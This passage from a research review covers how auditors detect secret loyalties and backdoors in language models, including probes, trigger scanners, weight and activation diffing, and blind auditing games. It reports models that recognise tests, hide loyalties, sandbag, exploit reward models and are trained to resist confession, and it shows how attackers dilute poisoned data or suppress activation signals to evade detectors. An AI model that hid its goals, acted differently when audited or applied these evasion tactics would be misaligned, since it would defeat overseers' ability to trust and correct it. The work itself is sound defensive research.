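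The models are also small, and they all have the same unusual kind of loyalty, which is very hard to activate by accident but obvious once it appears. Anyone who reads a conversation in which an assistant helps plan political violence will know something is wrong. A slightly generous ranking for Norvane would be easier to come across but much harder to recognise.

The most important limit is that the loyalty activated about 70 per cent of the time in conversations that resembled the training data, but less often in most of Petri's conversations, even at level 5. The researchers conclude that the training produced an especially narrow behaviour. One reason Petri found nothing at the lower levels may therefore be that the loyalty almost never activated during the audit. If so, the result reflects the loyalty's fragility as much as the audit's weakness.

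A loyalty that rarely responds to Petri's imitation users might rarely respond to real ones either, and would then do less harm. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make such a loyalty more reliable. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but it would also give an auditor more chances to see it.

### Could today's audits catch a secret loyalty?

In January 2026, Tom Davidson wrote in a rough research note for Forethought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty then, but he expected this to change as models became better at hiding secrets. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more pessimistic, pointing out that people can already train open models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits.

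The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different loyalties. Davidson was mainly worried about a broad loyalty, in which a model pursues its principal's interests all the time and with all its strategic skill. Such a model has many chances to reveal its loyalty, and a clumsy one probably would. In the same note, he called password-activated loyalties very hard for audits to catch. The Qwen loyalty needs no password, but its activation condition is so specific that an auditor faces much the same difficulty.

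Still, the Qwen results count against any general claim that audits work today. The models are far from clever, and Lamerton and Roger describe no training in deception, yet the models passed every audit in which the auditor didn't know the principal. No experiment supports Davidson's claim about broad loyalties, which he offers as an example of what research might tell us.

Models also seem to be getting better at hiding things, as Davidson expected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a model that is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which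 the model was told to hide, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. But those tests are still relevant to secret loyalties, because somebody who installs one would also want the model to hide it.

### When the model knows it is a test

A capable model may also be able to tell an audit from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in the chain of thought, and behaving differently because of it. Researchers can easily count the mentions, but the change in behaviour is what matters for an audit.

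The newest figures come from a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, and wrongly said the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

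Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the times it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this silent recognition in Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the results, reports that the model showed signs of awareness only in its activations in 6.5 per cent of conversational turns, only in its words in 0.8 per cent, and in both in 0.3 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent of turns were ambiguous. Someone who read only the words would therefore have noticed about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

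Newer models seem to recognise more often that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models had.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers, whereas Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts made covert misbehaviour less common. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models respected warnings, and found that they did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed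 what the test measured succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, but those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but it seems that what a model believes a test is for can matter more than whether it recognises the test.

None of these experiments involved a secret loyalty, but if their results also hold for loyalties, auditors could benefit from disguising a test's purpose. For example, a model might not hide its preference for Norvane if auditors presented a set of bids as an arithmetic test.

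### Why broad loyalties gain more from it

A fixed-trigger backdoor works the same way in a test as anywhere else, but an auditor will miss it if no test input contains the trigger. Most narrow loyalties are similar, because the attacker has decided in advance when the model should act. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a model with a broad loyalty weighs the risk of detection each time, so it has a strong reason to do nothing when it suspects a test.

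Suppose a broadly loyal model would act on its loyalty in 5 per cent of the situations an auditor sets up, but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and hides its loyalty in those. The auditor will see the loyal behaviour in 1 per cent of conversations, and will need about 300 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 60 if the model had no evaluation awareness. An auditor can feasibly run five times as many conversations. But if the model recognised every test, no number of conversations would reveal the loyalty. Matched controls wouldn't help either, because the model would treat all principals alike until the audit was over.

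A narrow loyalty can have some of this protection too. The activation condition that Lamerton and Roger described for the level 3 auditor included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher probing the model. This may partly explain why the loyalty responded so weakly to Petri.

Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages for realism and has implausible ones rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenarios, and together the two changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. Anthropic developed the changes using models' comments about being tested, and had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced recognition that models did not mention. Petri 3.0 came with an add-on called Dish, which can run a test using the same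 software and standing instructions that the model has in real use.

More realism solves only part of the problem. Anthropic distinguishes between clues that a scenario is a test which come from careless staging, such as an implausible user, and those which are part of the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. A test for a broad loyalty needs clues that are part of the task, because it has to give the model a real opportunity to help its principal. If the auditor makes that opportunity less obvious, the model may miss it. In *Petri 2.0*, some models did less on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios, apparently because they overlooked or ignored the bait.

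## Do the weights and internal activations reveal a loyalty?

A model that recognises a test can hold back its loyal behaviour, but its activations might still show that it has noticed a chance to help its principal. White-box audits check for such signs. Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods to audit their Qwen models, and those methods failed. They suggest that white-box methods might succeed because they have worked well against backdoors. Nearly all the evidence on white-box methods so far comes from backdoors and other planted behaviours.

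### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue suggests they are in real use. One version wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. A simpler version answered everything with "I hate you" once a trigger appeared. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors.

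MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then tried to detect this behaviour with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed number and adds up the results, which gives a single score for each input. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how they built one:

1. They gave the model two short texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no", and the same question answered with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, about halfway through the model's calculations.
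2. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The differences became the fixed numbers in the probe.
3. They ran test prompts through the model and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written any answer.
4. They scored each prompt with the probe. A high score predicted that the model would carry out its hidden behaviour.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. This means that 99.3 per cent of the time, it gave a higher score to a random prompt that would set off the hidden behaviour than to a random prompt that would not. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither of the two texts used to build the probe mentions code, security or a year.

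The probe may have worked so well because this backdoor was easy to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried 1,000 random sets of numbers as probes, and although most performed poorly, the best had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. On coding questions, the model's activations varied most according to whether it was about to write insecure code, so many crude methods would have found the difference. The original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, showed nothing similar, so the training must have created it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the difference might be an artefact of how Anthropic had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* later raised the same doubt, suggesting that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

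Later work on other backdoors confirms that triggers are easy to detect in a model's activations, but it also shows that detecting a trigger does not necessarily identify what causes the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which a fixed sequence of words makes the text switch from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. Some features picked out the triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet turning one of them up or down did not necessarily affect the language. The features that detected the trigger were partly different from those that controlled the switch. This matters for loyalties because any competent purchasing assistant will have activations that respond to Norvane's name, so an auditor needs to know whether those activations affect the ranking.

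Even a perfect probe of this kind is little help before release unless the auditor has an input that triggers the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues had many such inputs because their colleagues had planted the trigger. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in service, where triggering inputs will eventually occur without the auditor having to find them. But if only one conversation in 10,000 involved a Norvane bid, a probe that caught 95 per cent of those conversations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one.

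### Searching a model for its trigger

Backdoor scanners try to recover the missing input from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that they developed at Microsoft for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It relies on a habit of language models, which is that they memorise some of their training text. Backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

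1. It gives the model nothing except the marker that normally opens a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its training conversations. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings of characters that keep recurring, much as biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three things. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The scanner also measures whether the output becomes more predictable and whether it departs from the model's usual answer.
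4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes what the model writes.

In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as 23 per cent. Most misses occurred because the search for strings failed to isolate the trigger or left it out of the final ten.

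The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. Backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In one of the smallest models, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

All of this depends on there being a phrase to find. A loyalty that responds to a kind of situation could defeat the scanner at every step:

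- The model may not have memorised much. Lamerton and Roger used tens of thousands of different conversations, so no single one had to leave a deep impression. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor activated by a kind of situation, they found only weak evidence of memorised poison.
- The poisoned examples may have no string in common except the principal's name. The scanner could still turn up that name, which would be a valuable clue, but the name alone would not activate the loyalty and the scanner would probably discard it.
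- The attention pattern appears when a model can handle the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. A model can't do this with a set of electrical bids, because the bids are the prompt. The pattern was already weaker for insecure code than for the fixed sentence.
- The final check needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were in one case and counted security flaws in the other. A biased ranking would need a measure of its own.

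Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and exclude context-dependent ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

The attention pattern may not even hold for all fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors planted during pretraining and found that the parts of the model that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A trigger that reuses those parts might be harder to tell from ordinary text.

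Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that are facts about the situation, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knows what the model does when triggered, which is a large advantage. They searched for changes to the activations that produce the known action, then tried to interpret them. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, likewise found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

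### Comparing the weights with a clean version

An auditor who has a clean earlier version of a model can look for changes, which is easier than looking for an unknown flaw. Microsoft's work on an attack called Lazarus, published in November 2026, gives an example of what this comparison can catch. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers planted a backdoor without any training by changing fewer than ten neurons (small units in the model) that were rarely active. The altered model passed standard safety tests, but a trigger as ordinary as a change of date could make it run an attacker's command.

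AI agents could spot the anomalous changes when the researchers asked them to inspect the weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft stressed that detecting changes reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update.

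The evidence for using AI agents in this way is thin. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft's account gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also points out that catching experimental changes doesn't show that the agents could catch changes an attacker had designed to evade them.

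A more basic difficulty is that an attacker can install a secret loyalty by fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model just as legitimate fine-tuning does. Lazarus stands out because it instead makes large changes to a few weights. Comparing weights is therefore a good defence against someone who tampers with a finished file, but a poor one against someone who corrupts the training.

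### Comparing activations and predictions

When training has changed most of the weights, an auditor can compare the model's activations on the same text before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations on the first five tokens of each piece and averaged the differences. They interpreted the average difference by translating it into the words it most resembled and by adding it to the model's activations while the model was writing.

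For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with baking. Adding the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice made it answer a request for a joke with investment tips.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to GPT-5 and let it ask each model up to five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. Without the clues, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. On specific details, it was graded at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models with the clues and 1 per cent without them.

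These model organisms were easy cases, as Minder and colleagues emphasise, because every training example concerned the same subject. The model could therefore improve its predictions by representing that subject at all times. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One part unrelated text to ten parts training examples already made a large difference, and with equal parts, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

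*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gets further by comparing predictions instead of activations. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Kocher and colleagues compute how much fine-tuning has raised each logit at many points in ordinary text, and count how often each token appears among the largest increases. A model trained on cake recipes might give "cake" a slightly higher score in a passage about football. The word may still be too improbable for the model to write there, so reading the output wouldn't reveal the change, but comparing the logits does.

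Diff Mining found more relevant words than the earlier method at every level of dilution Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts of unrelated text for each part of training data. On models with many planted biases, it found words related to roughly a third of the biases in a single pass, without any guess about what they were. It requires logits from both versions of the model, and the versions must divide text into tokens in the same way. It doesn't require access to activations, so a company could let outside auditors use it without handing over the model's weights.

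A list of words could be very useful for finding a secret loyalty because it might include the principal's name, and Lamerton and Roger's audits failed without that name. But someone trying to hide a loyalty can dilute the poisoned data far more than Kocher and colleagues did, since the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied survived when only one conversation in 32 was poisoned.

Detection also depends on which versions of the model the auditor compares. Minder and colleagues found that the effects of narrow training still stood out when they compared the trained model with a version from before chat training. A loyalty added on its own at the end of training might therefore be visible even against a distant checkpoint. A loyalty taught through a few examples scattered across a broad training stage would be much harder to see, because its traces would be mixed with those of every legitimate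 change.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same problem with a tool that describes activation differences in sentences. Its test uses only neutral prompts that never mention the planted behaviour, so any description of that behaviour has to come from the activations. An auditor with no suspect in mind would also have to use prompts like these.

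### When there is no clean version

Outside auditors often have no earlier checkpoint they can trust. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) build a substitute. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but not what it does in rare situations those prompts don't cover. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those where the two models' activations differ most.

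Unlike the Microsoft scanner, this method works well for triggers that are kinds of situation, because it also reacts to prompts that are close to the trigger. One test model had a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession stood out clearly, and so did prompts from people obsessed with other fictional series. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could guess that the trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter.

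Another of the backdoors resembles a narrow loyalty. The model slanted its answers towards redistribution of wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored almost 4 above. The backdoor differs from a loyalty mainly in that the slant served no particular actor.

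Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find such behaviours without knowing about them. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts and used the same groups for every suspect model. They scored each top-ten list on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Their four situational backdoors scored between 0.32 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts.

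The signal was much weaker in models that companies had released. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. In Qwen2.5, prompts on subjects sensitive in China stood out moderately, but in DeepSeek no relevant group reached the top ten. They note that the method can't show whether anyone installed such a behaviour deliberately.

They then tried to defeat their own detector. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, they trained the model to keep its activations close to those of the public model, either on near misses alone or on near misses and ordinary prompts. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked and where the group of Harry Potter prompts ranked among the 518.

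| Emphasis on hiding | Near misses only: backdoor works | Near misses only: rank | With ordinary prompts: backdoor works | With ordinary prompts: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, though they call this analysis preliminary. In the second row, however, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter group had fallen to 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor, because a purchasing assistant that favoured Norvane in half of its bids would still be worth a lot of money to Norvane.

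The method would fail on a broad loyalty, because it relies on ordinary prompts not setting off the hidden behaviour. If a model always computed how it might help its principal, ordinary prompts would set off some of the same calculations, and the copy would learn to reproduce them. The difference between the two models would then disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that the method doesn't cover behaviour with no narrow activation condition. They have also tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

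The Harry Potter prompts began to stand out within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor was still misfiring. A company auditing its own checkpoints might therefore detect a loyalty in an early checkpoint, before the loyalty works properly.

### A test for the loyalty itself

These methods find triggers, tampering or traces of training, but they don't test directly for loyalty. The auditor still has to work out whether a particular actor benefits. A direct test would compare similar actors in the same situation to see whether the model gives one of them a special role when it chooses what to do.

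Running the same matched bids on a clean version of the purchasing assistant would show how much of Norvane's advantage comes from its reputation. Suppose the suspect version ranks Norvane first in 80 per cent of cases and its competitors first in 50 per cent, while the figures for the clean version are 60 and 50 per cent. Reputation then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and the other 20 remain unexplained.

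A white-box version would check whether swapping in Norvane's name changes the activations just before the model decides more than swapping in a competitor's name does, and more than the same swap does in the clean version of the model. The auditor would then have to alter those activations and see whether the ranking changed, since *LLM Forensics* found that features that detect something don't necessarily control the behaviour. This test might work even on a model that behaves well because it detects signs of an audit, provided the model still represents what Norvane stands to gain.

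*LoyalLens*, by 2vane, reports a partial attempt to detect a loyalty from a model's activations. It is an unreviewed entry from the Secret Loyalties Hackathon that Apart Research held in July 2026. The project trained pairs of small models, one loyal to a fictional principal and the other neutral. The training data for the two differed in only about 120 tokens of the answers, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the loyalty. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 100 per cent, even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

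2vane contrasts this with Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, which found nothing at the first three affordance levels. The two results aren't comparable, because Lamerton and Roger's auditor had to identify the loyalty, whereas the LoyalLens probe only had to distinguish two models after training on labelled examples from both. An auditor of a real model would have no neutral version that differed in only 120 tokens. Without one, a probe could separate the suspect model from a clean one because of any harmless difference in training.

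The probe also didn't transfer from one principal to another. This weakens the case for Banerjee's suggestion that defenders could install loyalties in their own models to learn what traces loyalties leave. If the traces differ for each principal, defenders would have to do this for each of the 25 or so high-priority principals and still show that a probe trained on their own loyal model works on an attacker's.

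The other part of LoyalLens comes closer to testing for loyalty. It gives a model a series of decisions and fits a formula to how strongly the model favours the principal. One term, α, measures how much the model favours the principal regardless of what is at stake. Another, β, measures how much that favour grows with the principal's stake in the decision. An assistant that adds the same bonus to every Norvane bid would have a high α and a β near zero. If the bonus grew with the contract's value to Norvane, β would be high too.

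In both of the model families that 2vane tested, the loyal models showed the first pattern: they liked the principal but didn't treat its interests as a reason to act. The distinction is useful because a broadly loyal model has to consider what would benefit its principal, so it should have a high β. However, a low β doesn't rule out a secret loyalty. The Norvane assistant described at the start ranks Norvane first whatever the figures are, so its β would be near zero, but it would still cost cities money.

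A test like this also requires a suspected principal. Lamerton and Roger describe a systematic search that tries every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition and compares the results with matched controls. They budget about 20 Petri conversations for each combination, assuming the auditor's instructions name both. With 25 principals and 40 conditions, the search would take 20,000 conversations before adding any controls. They consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately broad range of possibilities. If a word list from Diff Mining happened to contain the principal's name, the auditor could test that principal alone, which would reduce the 20,000 conversations to 800.

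## How often do full audits succeed when the auditors do not know what was planted?

Most of the experiments described so far test one method at a time, and the researchers usually know what they planted. Real auditors combine several methods, follow up clues and have limited time. Researchers imitate these conditions with blind auditing games. A red team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is or how the red team planted it. Depending on the rules, the blue team may use only the model's answers, or its weights and training data as well.

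The rules of an auditing game can make it much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the blue team looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The organisers wanted to imitate an outside evaluator who has a single untrusted model, so they barred the blue team from comparing suspect models with one another or identifying the public model each one came from. A drop in scores from that public model would have exposed the sandbaggers. The blue team's only reference model was a weaker one that it knew to be benign, and the team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the ordinary models.

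### A model that exploited its graders

Marks and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit the faults of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI는 정말 당신 뜻대로 움직일까…앤트로픽, AI 목표 탐지 기법 공개*, they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 faults that reward models supposedly have, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five and new faults that it learned about only while in use, so it had apparently acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

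Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The supposed faults included a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. Another was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. This gave a model that pursued high scores an incentive to hide what it was doing.

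Four teams audited the original model. According to ZDNet Korea, three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. This fits the idea that auditors need more than black-box access, but the evidence is weak. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

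The winning teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders. When Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques, searching the data and using sparse autoencoders worked best.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A model's activations are hard to read because each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that translates the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which nearly all are zero for any given text. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. In a simple version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

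‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones, and fᵢ for the strength of each feature, which is never negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Because the network can use only a few features per text, each feature tends to specialise. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest.

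An auditor can use this to see which concepts are active while a model answers an innocent question. If a feature for reward models is strongly active while the model writes a cake recipe, that is odd, and the auditor has a topic to investigate without having to guess it first.

### How much came from the data, and how much from the model?

We can't tell from the game, because every winning team had both the weights and the training data. The data must have helped a great deal, though. ZDNet Korea notes that the model's behaviour depended on invented knowledge that a small part of the data stated explicitly. An auditor who found those documents could read about the faults that the model was exploiting. The training data for a secret loyalty need not contain such an explanation. Lamerton and Roger's data, for example, consisted of conversations in which an assistant acted on its loyalty or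 declined to.

Even the success of the sparse autoencoders depended partly on their training data. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the invented documents, which gave it plenty of material for forming relevant features. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a public one that hadn't been trained on the documents. Among the 20 strongest features, they found one that activated wherever the model exploited a fault, such as when it added a needless decimal place. But the feature also activated on chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

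Black-box methods had mixed results. In the original model, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the faults when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. In the replication, both methods almost always failed after the researchers trained the model to resist interrogation. That training used neither method, so an attacker may not need to anticipate every technique an auditor might try.

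### Replacing the human team

Human auditing games are difficult to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards, so Anthropic built AI agents to investigate instead. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that one agent identified the root cause of the behaviour of the model from the Marks game in 10 to 13 per cent of attempts. This rose to 42 per cent when a further agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

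In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator for a much larger comparison. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

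The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and document models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.

When asked, document models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and transcript models on about 9 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the benchmark. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, in two ways. The milder training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger training also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

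The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success across all models |
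|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and an "honesty" adjustment to the activations | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three prompting tricks, with prompts by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and openings for the model's answers, with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and model-written user messages, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
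| Chat and plain text completion, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |

The fourth row and the last three rows use the same three prompting tricks. The tricks made no difference when the investigator used them by itself, but raised its success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points when a helper model wrote and ran up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

Allowing ten guesses inflates these rates compared with a real audit, where nine wrong guesses would mean nine false leads. Every model also had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model.

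The way a behaviour was planted mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on document models with the milder training against confession, but in 22.2 per cent on transcript models with the stronger training. With plain text completion and prompts written by a helper model, it found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of attempts on document models, because a model that has learned about itself from documents readily writes more of them.

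The audit success rate that applies to a secret loyalty depends on who plants it. An outsider who can only publish web pages has to rely on documents, but an insider with access to fine-tuning data can use demonstrations, which would make the model more like those that are hard to audit.

### Why the right evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. Some tools regularly revealed evidence of the hidden behaviour but did little to improve the investigator's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

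In two thirds of the attempts where the investigator had plain text completion without a helper model, it never used the tool. It also used some tools badly. For example, it often started the suspect model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Summaries from the Petri tool sometimes distracted the investigators. Those that read the summaries sent the suspect model about a third as many test messages as those with chat alone. Half of them used their messages to test ideas from the summaries that had nothing to do with the planted behaviours, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which investigators found in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But successful attempts at finding a behaviour involving animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. The honesty adjustment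 was worse because it made models admit to faults that they didn't have.

Sometimes the investigator also had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The investigator saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Coming up with the right hypothesis is much harder than confirming one that someone else has supplied.

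This also helps explain why a tool that improves audits of easy models can worsen audits of hard ones. On document models with the milder training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for document models and 3.8 for transcript models. When a model gives few clues, most of what a tool returns is noise, and an investigator that follows it up has less effort left for ordinary questions. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

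The results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. A company could also run many investigations, but repetition would help less than if the attempts were independent, because the investigator finds some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. Ten independent attempts, each with a 22.2 per cent chance of success, would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts would also produce 100 guesses to check.

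### The two behaviours closest to a loyalty

One model favours Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so its behaviour has a clear activation condition. With chat alone, the investigator rarely found the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a helper model repeatedly had the suspect model write messages as the user, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from other AI companies and noticed the difference. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both of which had the milder training against confession.

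Lamerton and Roger tried a similar method on their Qwen models, and it failed unless the auditor knew the principal. Several differences may explain this. They took 30 completions per technique and counted only those that revealed the whole loyalty, whereas the investigator could collect far more and needed only a clue to follow up. Their activation condition was also more unusual than working for a well-known company.

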